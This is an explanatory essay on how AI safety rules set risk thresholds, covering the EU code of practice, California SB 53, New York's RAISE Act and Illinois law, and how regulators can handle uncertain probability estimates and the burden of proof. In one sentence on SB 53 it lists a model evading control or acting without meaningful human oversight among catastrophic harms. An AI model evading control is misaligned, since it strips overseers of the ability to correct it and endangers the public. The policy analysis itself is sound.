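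The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for state-of-the-art methods, except when a company can conclusively rule out a risk with a simpler method. This exception will seldom apply to catastrophic risks, since few companies can conclusively rule them out.

American states have instead put a figure on severity. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law, sets a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which applies only to a "foreseeable and material risk" from a model. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The threshold therefore excludes gradual harm, which may account for much of the risk in the Delphi study.

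California's law doesn't set a probability above which a risk counts as material, so one company could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as immaterial while another treats a 1 in a million chance as material. Large developers choose their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, but they must publish them, along with summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

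The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) sets the same severity threshold for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law defines large developers as companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit in November.

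Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in January 2027. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws face some political risk because a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by early November 2026.

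So none of these state laws sets a risk threshold as Koessler and colleagues define it, with both a severity and a likelihood. The European code asks for both but leaves companies to set the acceptable level, which they may not be ready to do. The Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) describes a New York City Council hearing in October at which representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly state the level of catastrophic risk from AI.

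### When the estimate spans orders of magnitude

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and three equally credible risk models put the risk from a new AI system at one in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The median is below the limit, but the mean, about 1 in 3,000, is above it. Unless the regulator specifies which figure to use, it is unclear whether the system meets the limit, and a company could choose whichever figure let it proceed.

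A threshold can still settle a case when all the estimates fall on the same side of it. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits on transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and acceptable below 1 in a million. The LEAP experts' median for an AI catastrophe if progress is slow, spread evenly over the years to 2030, comes to about 1 in 5,600 a year, which is unacceptable by this standard. The 2022 superforecasters' median comes to about 1 in 80,000, which is between the two limits. Neither is in the acceptable range, and the catastrophe would kill at least 800,000 times as many people as the accidents used to set these limits. A society might reasonably accept more risk from AI than from dangerous cargo because it expects more benefit, but it would have to argue for that openly.

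Comparisons between systems can also be more reliable than absolute figures. One risk model might put the risk from an old system at 1 in 1,000,000 and from a new one at 1 in 100,000, while another gives 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The second model's estimates are a hundred times higher, but both models show a tenfold increase. A regulator could require more tests after any such increase. It couldn't use the ratio alone to decide whether to allow the system, because a negligible risk may still be negligible after a tenfold increase. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by noting that a 5% increase in deaths is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks.

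When the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that the risk is too high before it can stop a release, uncertainty favours the company, which then has little reason to fund research that might go against it. If the company must show that the risk is low enough, uncertainty delays the release. The company then has a strong reason to fund better estimates, but also to make them look more certain than they are.
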